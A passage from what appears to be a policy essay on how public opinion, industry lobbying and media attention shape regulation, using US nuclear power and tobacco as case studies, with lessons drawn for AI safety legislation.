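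Andrew Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires..."?*, asked Enns whether the political conclusion had changed much, since proposals still pass more often when affluent people support them more strongly than others do. Enns replied that legislators have no data on these gaps in support and so couldn't be acting on them, which means something else must explain the pattern. The explanation could well be the influence of organised business or the very rich. The 90th percentile in these surveys is a family with an income of about $155,000 a year, which Enns points out could be two schoolteachers in California.

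Enns finds that the opinions of the public as a whole and the positions of business groups both predict which policies are adopted, and that their effects are too similar to distinguish statistically. The evidence no longer supports the claim that ordinary people have no influence, but it still supports the claim that organised business has a great deal. Business influence is probably the more important of the two for AI safety legislation.

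### What legislators think their voters want

Public opinion can affect a legislator's vote only if the legislator knows about it and cares. There are decent reasons to expect both. Soroka and Wlezien note in *Degrees of Democracy* that politicians grew more reliably interested in keeping voters happy as politics became a career, and that polling has made it easier to find out what voters want.

The evidence from individual votes is less encouraging. In 23 American states, citizens can collect signatures to put a newly passed law to a referendum, so legislators and then voters in their districts vote on the same law. Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, compared these votes for 33 laws in ten states, on subjects from same-sex marriage to hunting wolves from aircraft. Of 4,192 votes by legislators, 66 percent matched the majority in the district. The share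 is probably higher for ordinary laws, because people seldom petition against laws with broad support.

When legislators' ideology conflicted with opinion in their district, they voted with their ideology 72 percent of the time. Legislators from competitive districts were no more likely to vote as their constituents wanted, and neither were those eligible for re-election. Matsusaka concludes that elections work mainly by selecting people who already agree with their voters, and much less by making legislators afraid of losing their seats. If that is right, a swing in opinion about AI would change few sitting members' votes. Its main effect would come through the next election, and only if voters choose candidates partly on that issue.

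Some legislators also misjudge their voters' views. In a study published in 2018, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked thousands of American state legislators and candidates to estimate support for various policies in their districts. Politicians of both parties, Republicans especially, thought their voters were considerably more conservative than they were. Broockman and Skovron suspect that the people who contact politicians are unrepresentative.

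Correcting legislators' misjudgments of public opinion can change their votes. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexico residents about a spending proposal and gave the district results to a random half of the state's House members. Those members were much more likely than the rest to vote with their districts. But the study covered one vote on a simple spending question, with no strong lobby against the public's view, so a campaign group shouldn't expect the same effect from sending legislators polls on AI.

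Polls can also mislead a conscientious legislator. Matsusaka points out that they usually ask about the idea of a law without its details, and that early polls on ballot measures predict the results poorly. A bill that 75 percent of people like in principle may lose support after months of advertisements about what it would do to jobs.

### Quiet politics

The best-known account of why salience matters so much is *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper. It examines the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers mostly got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in power. Voters weren't interested, so politicians had little to gain by learning the subject and relied on the managers' expertise. Newspapers and voters did care about executive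 pay, so politicians saw a chance to win votes, and the companies' expertise counted for less.

Lax and Phillips's finding about salient issues fits this account, while Matsusaka found no reliable sign that legislators followed their districts more closely when the media paid more attention. Matsusaka's result contradicts the account less than it seems to, because a law that has provoked a petition drive has already drawn a fair amount of public attention. The sample therefore contains few of the obscure issues where Culpepper would expect the public to lose.

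Much AI safety legislation concerns details that tend to attract little public attention, such as how much computing power should bring a model under the law or how soon a company must report an incident. Companies know far more about these details than legislators do. Polls may show large majorities for AI safety rules, but those majorities have little influence on details they don't follow.

Public outcry doesn't guarantee a law either. In the spring of 2018, American newspapers reported that officials were separating migrant children from their parents at the Mexican border. *Braking for Immigrants?* (Schuck, 2025), a master's thesis, describes the response. Protests spread across the country, and reuniting the families had bipartisan support. The pressure led President Trump, who could act alone, to sign an order meant to end the practice. A new law needed the agreement of both chambers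 of Congress. Members introduced a handful of bills, but none got beyond the first stages, and no immigration bill became law that year.

Schuck also tested whether coverage speeds bills up or slows them down, using 1,595 immigration bills from 2009 to 2020, of which only 24 became law. Coverage of immigration in general made no detectable difference. Coverage that used the phrase "illegal immigration" was associated with slightly slower passage. This is weak evidence, because the statistical analysis included only 20 successful bills, and bills that stay alive longer seem to collect more coverage simply by lasting. Wolfe's earlier study of Congress also found that coverage tends to slow bills.

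In 1962, by contrast, publicity about thalidomide got a stalled drug bill through Congress in a few months. The difference may be that few senators wanted to defend the drug, so new attention brought the bill new supporters. On immigration, attention draws in both sides, and each finds something to object to. If that is the reason, AI safety bills will move fastest before the two parties take opposite positions.

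### Who pays and who gains

The political scientist James Q. Wilson gave a different reason why popular laws fail. In work from the 1970s and in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he asked who expects to gain from a policy and who expects to lose. People with a lot at stake organise, while people who each stand to win or lose a little mostly don't. He therefore distinguished four kinds of politics, depending on whether the gains and the losses each fall on a few people or are spread across many.

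| | Costs spread over many people | Costs fall on a few |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits spread over many people** | Majoritarian politics, such as state pensions | Entrepreneurial politics, such as car safety rules |
| **Benefits go to a few** | Client politics, such as subsidies for one industry | Interest-group politics, such as laws on trade unions |

AI safety rules belong in the same category as car safety rules. Requirements to test frontier models or publish safety plans apply to a few companies, which know what compliance will cost them and can afford to lobby. Everyone benefits from a lower chance of disaster, but no one can identify the people a rule will save, so the beneficiaries don't organize to support it.

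Wilson expected such laws to be nearly impossible to pass. He explained the ones that do pass by pointing to skilled policy entrepreneurs, who use a scandal or crisis to rouse the public and put opponents on the defensive by accusing them, in his words, of "deforming babies or killing motorists". Kefauver's use of thalidomide closely fits this description. After the law passes, public attention fades but the companies stay involved, so the new agency may hear most from the companies it regulates.

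In this scheme, the politics of a law depend on who people believe will bear its costs, which is open to argument. AI companies have good reason to say that a safety law will burden start-ups, open-source programmers and customers, and weaken the whole country in its competition with China. If the public accepts this, the issue becomes one of majoritarian politics, and voters may decide that the benefits don't justify the costs. A federal law that preempted state rules without replacing them would belong to client politics, since a few companies would gain a lot and everyone else would bear a small extra risk. Wilson's account implies that such a law is easiest to pass when it gets little public attention.

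The grid fits AI imperfectly because it treats the regulated companies as a single camp. A company that already tests its models loses little when the law makes its competitors do so too, which may be part of why Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53. The grid also doesn't predict when a scandal will happen or whether anyone will be ready to take advantage of it.

### Most campaigns change nothing

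For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues asked more than 300 lobbyists and officials in Washington what they had been working on most recently. They identified 98 issues from the answers, ranging from obscure to famous, and followed each one for four years.

Policy didn't change on about 60 percent of the issues. Where it did, the change was usually substantial. Money was a surprisingly poor predictor of who won, but the researchers didn't conclude that money is harmless. They argued that existing policy already reflects the power of those who won earlier fights, and that the side defending it usually needs only to raise doubts while other business takes up lawmakers' time.

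This inertia first helps AI companies, because existing law usually requires little of them. A safety law would eventually have the same advantage, because its opponents would have to get a repeal through the same committees and would probably fail about as often.

### The thermostat

So far, opinion has pushed policy. Policy also pushes back on opinion. Christopher Wlezien (1995) compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops calling when the room has warmed up. The model is one line long:

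R = P* − P

P* is the amount of a policy that people would ideally like, P is the amount they have, and R, their relative preference, is how much more or less they want than they have. Pollsters usually ask whether the government is doing too much, too little or about the right amount, and the answers track R rather than P*. Wlezien found that when American governments raised spending on defence or social programmes, public support for more spending fell.

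Suppose five voters each have an ideal strictness for AI safety rules, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ideals are 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80, and present law is at 10. The average relative preference, which is the average ideal minus present law, is 50 − 10 = 40, and all five voters tell a pollster that the government is doing too little. The legislature then passes a weak bill that moves the law to 40. The average relative preference drops to 50 − 40 = 10, and now three voters say "too little" and two say "too much". Support for stricter rules has fallen from 100 to 60 percent, although no voter's ideal has changed.

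Then an accident raises every voter's ideal by 20 points, to an average of 70. Relative preference goes back up to 30, but without the weak law it would have gone to 60. The weak law has therefore halved the pressure after the accident, and a senator who wants to do nothing can truthfully say that the legislature has already acted.

This is a real worry for anyone tempted to accept a weak bill, but I would not rely too heavily on the arithmetic or the model itself.

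The example assumes that voters notice the law. People notice large changes in defence spending, but few will know that a state now requires AI companies to publish safety plans, and a law can't satisfy people who haven't heard of it. The law may affect legislators more, since they know about it and have other things to do.

A weak law can also raise demand later. If it makes companies report serious incidents, the public may learn of dangers that would otherwise have stayed private, and P* goes up. Baumgartner and Jones's theory suggests a similar effect, because a new agency gives later reformers somewhere to start. Wlezien's evidence comes mostly from budgets, where more spending doesn't reveal new hazards. Advocates choosing between a weak bill and no bill should therefore probably give more weight to whether the bill will produce information than to how strict it is.

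The thermostat also works in the other direction, so weakening rules increases demand for new ones. If Congress preempted the weak law in the example and returned the rules to 10, relative preference after the accident would rise from 30 to 60. The companies that had asked for preemption would then face twice as much public demand for new rules.

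## How did nuclear power lose public favour, and how did regulation follow?

Baumgartner and Jones first developed punctuated equilibrium theory by studying American nuclear power. The industry began with a friendly regulator, a protective committee in Congress and an admiring press, but had lost all three by the late 1970s. The case is also a good test of whether laws follow public opinion, because regulation tightened years before most Americans turned against reactors.

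### The closed circle of the 1950s

In 1946 Congress put the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge of atomic technology and made the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, responsible for writing atomic energy laws and overseeing the AEC. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors and told the AEC both to promote the industry and to regulate its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the safety work, acknowledges in an official history that the AEC devoted most of its attention and resources to weapons and to promoting commercial power.

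The Joint Committee faced few of the usual checks. On most subjects several congressional committees overlap and limit one another, but this one had nuclear power largely to itself. According to Power Magazine, three of the Joint Committee's members also joined the Senate's appropriations committee for atomic matters from 1951, which gave them a say over funding. Officials made many basic decisions behind closed doors and then announced them, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1982). The electric utilities were reluctant to take up nuclear power at first. Bernard Cohen, a physicist who defended nuclear power, writes that Congress pressed them to do so, partly by threatening to build government plants that would compete with theirs. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) calls the resulting alliance of the utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Joint Committee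 the "uranium triangle".

Its most revealing product was the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. At the AEC's request, one of its laboratories had estimated that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and manufacturers didn't want to build without protection. Congress added $500 million of public money and capped total liability at $560 million, or 8 percent of the estimated property damage. This was client politics in Wilson's sense, and hardly anyone outside the subsystem objected.

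In their book proposal, *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) write that Americans in 1955 expected atomic electricity to be "too cheap to meter", but two decades later were just as convinced that it was dangerous and "somehow devious".

### Which indicator moved first

Baumgartner and Jones wanted to know when nuclear power's public image changed and whether policy changed with it. They counted the articles on nuclear power listed in the *Readers' Guide*, an index of popular American magazines, and judged from the titles whether each was favourable or hostile. They also counted congressional hearings, noted which committees held them, and collected data on regulation and share prices. They then plotted each series over several decades and looked at the order in which the series changed direction, without using elaborate statistics.

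Favourable titles greatly outnumbered hostile ones into the 1960s, but by the end of that decade hostile titles outnumbered favourable ones. Hearings multiplied in the 1970s as committees with no stake in the industry began to hold them. Benson later collected licensing records that date the regulatory changes more precisely. The table combines these findings with data on reactor orders and polls.

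| Indicator | When it turned |
|---|---|
| Formal objections to reactor licences | The norm from about 1968 |
| Tone of magazine titles | Mostly hostile by the end of the 1960s |
| Time to approve construction | Already rising in the late 1960s; average of 14 months for permits issued before July 1971, 33 months for applications filed later |
| New regulatory guides on reactor design and construction | None before November 1970; 36 in 1973 |
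| Reactor orders | About 40 in 1973, four in 1975, two in 1978 |
| National polls | Favourable for most of the 1970s; mostly opposed in the 1980s |

The guides probably overstate the change, because they are the staff's advice on how to satisfy the rules, and some early ones explained requirements that were already old. But the approval times also suggest a change in the same direction.

Magazine coverage, formal objections and approval times all began to change within a few years of each other, so the data can't show that magazines caused the regulation. They do show that mass opinion shifted last. In 1976, voters in seven states rejected ballot measures to restrict nuclear power, in California by about two to one. The regulators of the early 1970s were therefore responding to a minority that cared a lot, had lawyers and could find scientists who agreed with it, rather than to a hostile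 majority.

*Point Predictions and the Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* (2015) later tested the link between attention and policy with more formal methods. It reports that the attention of Congress and the president could predict particular shifts in the federal budget for nuclear research. This supports the theory's claim about attention in Washington, but not its claims about the public.

### Two accidents, two receptions

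In October 1966, part of the fuel melted in the Fermi reactor, about thirty miles from Detroit, and the national press took little notice. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led the news for days. In a 1989 study of how television, newsmagazines, cartoonists and columnists treated nuclear power, Gamson and Modigliani attributed the difference to the interpretations available to journalists at the time of each accident.

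In 1966 there was really only one interpretation of nuclear power, "progress". In this view, atomic power was the next stage of economic development, critics were standing in its way, and a melted fuel assembly was a technical setback. By the late 1970s there were several competing interpretations. In the "runaway" interpretation, people had built something they could no longer control. In "public accountability", the trouble was companies and officials who put profit first and hid the risks. Advocates of "soft paths" rejected nuclear power as part of a wasteful way of life, and others simply said it cost too much. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, supporters also began arguing that reactors would free the country from foreign oil. Some commentators accepted arguments from both sides and called nuclear power a bargain with the devil.

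So when the accident came, reporters had the hostile stories ready. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* describes the *Time* cover, which put an ominous photograph of the reactor under the words "Nuclear Nightmare", and says the press then looked for faulty construction and incompetent managers at other plants.

The comparison suggests that an accident damages a technology's public image most when critics have already weakened it. It is an imperfect comparison, because the later accident also lasted longer, happened closer to the national press and led officials to advise some residents to leave.

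### The opponents find better venues

The first opponents of nuclear power were mostly local residents. In the early 1960s they fought planned reactors at Bodega Bay in northern California and at Ravenswood in New York City, and both utilities withdrew after AEC staff indicated that approval was unlikely. Benson reports that the opponents still came away more suspicious of the AEC, which they thought secretive and too ready to play down the danger. One Californian activist denounced "the tyranny of scientific priesthood", attacking the image of expertise that had kept outsiders away.

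Opponents of nuclear power found their best opportunity in the National Environmental Policy Act, which had little to do with reactors. In force from January 1970, it required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland argued in court that the AEC was not complying, and in July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed. The AEC had to write its own environmental statement for each plant, without relying on the utility's report or other agencies' reviews, and it had to consider more than radiation. Licensing stopped for about 18 months while the AEC changed its procedures. Applications awaiting a construction permit at the time of the ruling took 40 months on average.

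The AEC could have appealed but chose not to. President Nixon had just replaced its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, a chemist who had worked on the atomic bomb, with James Schlesinger, an economist. That October Schlesinger told an industry audience not to expect the AEC to "fight the industry's political, social and commercial battles". A routine appointment can therefore lead an agency to leave a policy monopoly.

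Public hearings then damaged the AEC's remaining credibility. In 1972 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, criticised the emergency systems meant to cool a reactor's core after an accident, and the AEC opened hearings on new standards. The hearings ran for 18 months, produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony and included an alliance of sixty campaign groups. The most harmful allegation was that the AEC had intimidated its own dissenting engineers. The AEC adopted stricter criteria and, unusually, applied them to reactors that already had licences.

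Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. Its safety work went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975, and its research and promotion went to a separate energy agency. The Joint Committee lost a series of votes, and several of its longtime members retired or lost their seats in the 1976 elections. In 1977 Congress abolished the committee and gave its powers to other committees with fewer members who supported the industry.

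Restricting nuclear power through the states was harder because federal law preempted them on radiation safety. A court had struck down Minnesota's attempt to set stricter limits than the AEC's. In 1976, days before California's voters rejected the ballot measure, the state's legislature barred new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. California defended the law as economic policy, since a plant with nowhere to put its waste might have to close. The Supreme Court upheld the law on that ground in 1983, so states could still restrict reactors for economic reasons.

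States could also take part in the NRC's licensing cases. Benson counted the documents that each state government filed and found that approval of an operating licence took about 9 percent longer when a state was one standard deviation more active. This doesn't prove that the states caused the delays, since they may have picked the most troubled plants. After the Calvert Cliffs ruling, liberal states filed far more than conservative ones, a gap that had not existed before, which shows nuclear power becoming an issue that divided Americans along ordinary political lines.

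### What Three Mile Island added

By the time of the accident, then, utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors. They never finished any that they ordered between 1974 and 1978.

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the second reactor on Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held and little radiation got out. But for several days nobody could say whether the accident would get worse. The governor advised pregnant women and small children nearby to evacuate, and more than 100,000 people left. A film about a reactor accident and its cover-up, *The China Syndrome*, had opened twelve days earlier.

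The Three Mile Island accident turned public opinion against nuclear power, as polls from the 1980s show, and damaged the reputations of both the industry and its new regulator, the NRC. The decade of lawsuits before it had done neither. As a result, the reform of 1974 won less trust than Congress had hoped. J. Samuel Walker, who grew up in the area, joined the NRC that June and later became its historian. In *Three Mile Island*, he remembers an acquaintance there asking, in "a none-too-friendly tone", what the agency expected him to do for them.

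Regulation after the Three Mile Island accident also made existing plants more expensive to run. The NRC stopped issuing licences until February 1980 while its staff dealt with the accident and reviewed the rules. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* reports that the NRC hired 146 inspectors and gave them stricter training, and that a 1995 economic study found plants "substantially less profitable" under the new regime. The industry also reorganised, partly to avoid harsher regulation.

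The NRC also began to require workable evacuation plans, which gave states and counties nearly a veto because the plans needed their help. At Shoreham on Long Island, a utility had applied in the late 1960s to build a $271 million plant. The New Republic's *Somebody Fouled Up*, written as the first hearings dragged on, describes how an application that everyone had thought routine became a national test case. After Three Mile Island, Suffolk County and New York State refused to cooperate on an evacuation plan, arguing that nobody could evacuate Long Island in an emergency. The utility finished the plant for more than $5 billion and in 1989 agreed to close it, before it had operated commercially.

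France and Japan also heard about the accident, but both kept building nuclear plants. In a study that Benson cites, Cohen, McCubbins and Rosenbluth attribute the difference between Japan and the United States to the number of points at which American opponents can block a decision. Having many such points usually protects existing policy. In this case, the policy was to keep approving plants, but each plant needed many separate approvals, so the same institutions helped the critics.

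### Did regulation stop construction, or did economics?

Supporters of nuclear power often say that frightened regulators killed a good technology, and construction times and costs did rise sharply. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that American plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, while by the late 1970s the same types routinely took 150 to 200. The cost per kilowatt of capacity, excluding interest, rose from roughly $1,000 to nearly $11,000 for plants at the top of the range.

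The best evidence that something peculiar to the United States drove up its reactor costs comes from other countries. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those ever built. Costs rose much more slowly in many of the other countries, and fell in some places and periods, so rising costs were not inevitable. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, one of the three argues that delays and costs rose sharply after Three Mile Island for the third of the American fleet then under construction, and that the country stopped building reactors as a result.

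Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected that the study used data selectively and ignored problems with the French figures. They also objected to its use of "overnight" cost, which is what a plant would cost if it could be built in one night, with no interest to pay. This measure leaves out the interest that delay adds. If a utility has borrowed $1 billion for a finished plant and waits two years for its licence, it owes an extra $82 million at 4 percent a year, or $254 million at 12 percent, which is nearer to what borrowers paid around 1980.

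The example also shows why the two explanations are hard to separate, since the cost depended on both the delay caused by the regulator and the interest rate set by the economy. Differences between countries may also have causes other than regulation. France had one state-owned utility that built a few designs repeatedly, whereas dozens of American utilities ordered plants to their own specifications and often started building before the design was complete. In a 2020 item-by-item analysis of American costs, Eash-Gates and colleagues traced more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising labour, and found that safety rules explained only part of the rest.

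The timing counts against the Breakthrough Institute's version. Orders collapsed in 1974 and 1975, four years before the accident. They had peaked in 1973, the year AEC staff issued the most new guides, so stricter rules apparently did not deter utilities at that point, although utilities may not yet have understood what the rules would cost. The price of oil then rose, and growth in electricity demand later fell by more than half. Utilities cancelled coal plants as well. Most likely, weak demand ended the orders, and regulation, high interest rates and poor management then made the plants already under construction ruinously expensive.

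Protesters don't seem to have been the main cause of the delays either. The economist Linda Cohen, whose 1979 study Benson takes as a model, examined the objections that opponents raised in construction hearings. Officials rejected or set aside 89 of the 103 substantive objections, and judged only four both major and correct. Yet cases with objections about accident safety took about 11 months longer than others from the same year. Cohen attributed this to the NRC staff's own uncertainty about whether the reactors were safe. Terry Lodge, a lawyer who fought nuclear plants in Ohio, also played down opponents' role in the industry's collapse, calling them "gnats flying around the giant's head."

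The delay was not necessarily wasted. Benson compared how often reactors reported safety incidents between 1984 and 2020. A 1 percent longer review for an operating licence was associated with about 0.4 percent fewer incidents a month, after controlling for the reactor's age, technical features and other conditions. Benson stresses that this is a correlation, and the incidents were mostly minor. The finding also does not show whether any extra safety was worth the delay.

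### The image recovers

Nuclear power had already regained some public support by 1994, when Gallup first asked about it and 57 percent of Americans were in favour, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* Support reached 62 percent in 2010. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima the next year, but supporters still outnumbered opponents in Gallup's polls until 2015. The only majority against came in 2016, which Gallup connects with cheap petrol. By March 2025 support was back at 61 percent. In these polls, energy prices seem to have affected support at least as much as accidents did, or at any rate accidents abroad.

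Other pollsters found the same rise. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* reports that the share who wanted more plants rose from 43 percent in 2020 to about six in ten in 2025. Support is still fairly mild. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that a record 46 percent want more emphasis on nuclear power, but 53 percent would oppose a plant in their own area. That opposition is down from 63 percent in 2001, and well below the seven in ten who told Gallup they would oppose an AI data centre nearby. Polling by Bisconti Research (2026) suggests that worry about energy lies behind the change, since the people most worried about it are the most supportive of reactors.

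Nuclear power also divides the parties less than other sources of energy. In Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026), 54 percent of Republicans and 38 percent of Democrats want the government to encourage it, both up since 2022. Climate change has given some on the left a reason to reconsider nuclear power, and AI companies' need for electricity has given investors a reason too. Little of this change comes from new discoveries about safety. The public is again paying attention to the old image of nuclear power as progress, which had never gone away.

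State laws have loosened too, in at least one case before the polls turned in favour of nuclear power. Wisconsin set strict conditions on new reactors in 1983, to wide coverage and some celebration. It repealed them on 1 April 2016, within weeks of the poll in which most Americans opposed nuclear energy. *No conflict, no coverage* (2018) found that the state's newspapers mostly left out the environmental groups that condemned the repeal, and took their sources and the theme of progress from politicians and the industry. An editor at the *Wisconsin State Journal* said that "it just didn't seem like an active issue". This seems to fit Schattschneider's account, in which the winning side in a conflict has no wish to draw in a wider public. Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia later lifted their own restrictions, and Illinois lifted its ban for small reactors in 2023.

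Congress followed in 2024 with the ADVANCE Act. It cut fees for companies developing new kinds of reactor and required the NRC to speed up its reviews and rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not needlessly limit the use of nuclear energy. Congress attached the act to a bill on grants to fire departments, which the Senate passed by 88 votes to 2. The government also offered a $1.5 billion loan to restart a closed reactor in Michigan.

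President Trump went much further in May 2025, ordering the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to completely rewrite its rules. He dismissed one of its commissioners the next month. The American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* (2026) describes an agency with new members, a new chairman from January 2026 and a mandate to rebuild its regulations and workforce. Opponents, in articles carried by the campaign site PeaceWorker, say that the cuts to safety rules go too far and that the NRC was never a strict regulator. The Energy Department now promotes nuclear power, so Congress has not quite recreated the AEC. But after an accident, a regulator with orders to help the industry grow would struggle to persuade people that it had put safety first.

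## Why did strong tobacco regulation come 45 years after the Surgeon General's warning?

American regulators tightened the rules on nuclear reactors before most of the public had turned against reactors, but the public supported regulating cigarettes long before Congress passed a strong law. On 11 January 1964 the Surgeon General, the federal government's senior public health official, published a report concluding that smoking caused lung cancer in men. About two-thirds of Americans already wanted a health warning on every packet, yet Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over cigarettes until June 2009.

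Tobacco had a protective policy subsystem much like nuclear power's. Marshall (2014) recounts in *Smoking, Public Policy, and Public Opinion* that members of Congress from tobacco-growing states sat on or chaired important committees, and that they and the Agriculture Department looked after the farmers and manufacturers. Unlike nuclear power, tobacco also had millions of devoted customers. In 1954, 47 percent of American adults smoked.

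### A short scare

In July 1963 the public relations director of Brown & Williamson, a large manufacturer, wrote to colleagues that the industry agreed it faced a "grave crisis". *Compromise or Capitulation* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) quotes the letter as evidence of how vulnerable the industry was.

Smokers panicked for only a few months. Many switched to pipes and cigars, but most of the lost cigarette sales had come back by the end of March 1964. According to U.S. News & World Report's *Smoking Scare What's Happened to It* (1965), Americans bought 494.5 billion cigarettes in 1964, 3 percent below the record set in 1963.

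Support for a warning label changed even less. An industry-funded survey found 65 percent in favour and 22 percent against on the day before the report came out, 72 to 21 a few days later, and 64 to 25 after six weeks. Marshall argues that the report greatly changed what people believed about the dangers of smoking, but the policy they wanted stayed about the same. The report's main political effect was to make officials take the subject seriously.

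### A warning the industry could live with

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, was considering requiring a warning, and people around the country were calling for state and local limits on cigarette marketing. Under pressure, the FTC deferred to Congress, where the tobacco industry had more support. Early proposals for a label named cancer, heart disease and death, according to *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention*. The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965 required only "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", and the companies put it on the side of the packet.

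The rest of the act helped the companies more than the label hurt them. It barred any other compulsory health statement on packets, stopped the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements until mid-1969, and preempted state and local rules on the same subject. According to the Congressional Research Service, one of the act's declared purposes was to spare commerce from "diverse, non-uniform, and confusing" regulations. Manufacturers that might have had to fight fifty state legislatures and an unfriendly agency now had to deal only with Congress.

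The label also helped companies in court, where they could answer a sick smoker's lawsuit by pointing out that every packet had carried a warning. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), smokers could still sue for fraud, but they could not argue that advertisements after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings.

The public seemed content with the warning label. In a December 1966 Harris poll, 76 percent approved of it and 10 percent did not. When asked about moving it to a more visible place, 57 percent saw no need and 32 percent wanted it moved.

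### Leaving television

The next threat to the companies came from a lawyer named John Banzhaf. The Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) "fairness doctrine" required broadcasters to air both sides of controversial questions, and Banzhaf thought cigarette commercials might legally count as controversial. He complained, and in 1967 the FCC ruled that stations showing cigarette commercials had to give free time to antismoking messages, about one for every three commercials.

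The anti-smoking messages worked well enough to alarm the cigarette companies. The National Cancer Institute's *The Role of the Media* (2020) reports an estimate that the messages cut consumption by 531 cigarettes per person a year, while the companies' advertising raised it by only 95. The two effects are hard to separate precisely because both kinds of advertisement ran at the same time, but EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban* reports that sales dropped nearly 7 percent by 1970.

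In 1969 the FCC proposed banning cigarette commercials. That July Joseph Cullman, speaking for the industry's Tobacco Institute, told a Senate subcommittee that the companies were willing to stop advertising on radio and television by September 1970. Congress passed a ban that took effect on 2 January 1971. Once the commercials ended, broadcasters no longer had to give free airtime to antismoking messages, and most of those messages disappeared. Cigarette sales rose 4.1 percent from 1971 to 1973. The political scientist Gideon Doron later cited the ban as a case of "industry's using regulation for its own purposes".

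Glantz and colleagues, tobacco control researchers and advocates, call the ban a strategic error by the health groups that negotiated it. That seems right about the short run. But the adult population was also growing in those years, so a 4 percent rise in total sales doesn't prove that the ban backfired.

### Other people's smoke

The strongest defence of cigarettes was that smokers had chosen the risk themselves. Even Joseph Califano, who campaigned loudly against smoking as President Carter's health secretary, thought that once citizens had the facts, "government can properly do no more". He made one exception, for protecting the rights of non-smokers, and over the next two decades opponents of smoking used that exception to get many laws passed.

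In the 1970s non-smokers mostly complained that smoke was unpleasant. Research then gave them a stronger argument, and in 1986 the Surgeon General concluded that breathing other people's smoke could cause lung cancer. *A Historical Review of Efforts to Reduce Smoking in the United States* describes this change as "from annoyance to carcinogen". In January 1991 Stanton Glantz and William Parmley published an article in the journal *Circulation* on second-hand smoke and heart disease. It got wide news coverage, and tobacco companies began another round of damage control. Landman and Glantz (2009) list industry consultants and associates who publicly attacked Glantz's work, and say the Environmental Protection Agency's assessment of second-hand smoke came out two and a half years late, in December 1992. Glantz is describing a campaign against himself, so the account isn't neutral, but it rests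 on the industry's own documents.

In Stone's terms, the smoker had changed from someone who accepted a risk into someone who imposed it on others, such as a waitress. Congress acted where that imposed risk was easiest to see, in aircraft. Despite fierce industry opposition, it banned smoking on flights of two hours or less in 1988 and six hours or less in 1989, and by 2000 the ban covered all flights to and from the United States. Glantz and colleagues call this the only unequivocal health victory over tobacco in Congress.

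### Cities and the laws that stopped them

Opponents of smoking had good reason to look beyond Congress. Marshall compared 59 proposed federal restrictions, from the mid-1960s to 2010, with national polls from about the same time. Most people favoured 70 percent of the proposals, and 47 percent of all the proposals took effect. Proposals with majority support succeeded 56 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for those without it. Where a proposal was decided mattered about as much as whether the public supported it. Congress backed new restrictions in 50 percent of the cases it dealt with, compared with 63 percent in litigation and 86 percent in federal agencies.

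These numbers are small, and advocates took each proposal to the venue where they expected to win. Marshall also found that publicity made little difference. Popular restrictions passed slightly more often when the *New York Times* had paid them little attention, which weakens the case that public attention alone can overcome an industry.

City councils were even more receptive to smoking restrictions. From the 1970s, local groups such as Groups Against Smoking Pollution in California asked them to ban smoking in public buildings, then in workplaces and eventually in restaurants and bars. Tobacco companies could lobby fifty state legislatures more easily than thousands of councils, whose members met the complaining neighbours in person. By 2001, 3,292 municipalities had ordinances restricting smoking, 706 of them in California.

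The tobacco industry responded to local smoking restrictions by seeking preemption at state level. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* (Mowery, Babb et al., 2012) reports that tobacco executives worried in internal documents that smoke-free laws would make smoking less acceptable and reduce sales. In public, usually through other organisations, they spoke of a "level playing field" for businesses in different towns. Their allies in a legislature often introduced a bill soon after the state's first local ordinance. The bill typically set weak statewide limits with many exemptions and barred towns from going further. According to *A Qualitative Study to Explore Perception of Impacts of Preemption*, more than thirty states had some form of tobacco preemption at the peak in the 1990s.

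The companies used the same tactic against state warning labels on smokeless tobacco. In 1985, Massachusetts passed a law requiring a label, and by January 1986, 26 states had done so. According to *Origins in the USA in the 1980s of the warning*, this pushed the manufacturers to negotiate a federal warning that would override the states' versions.

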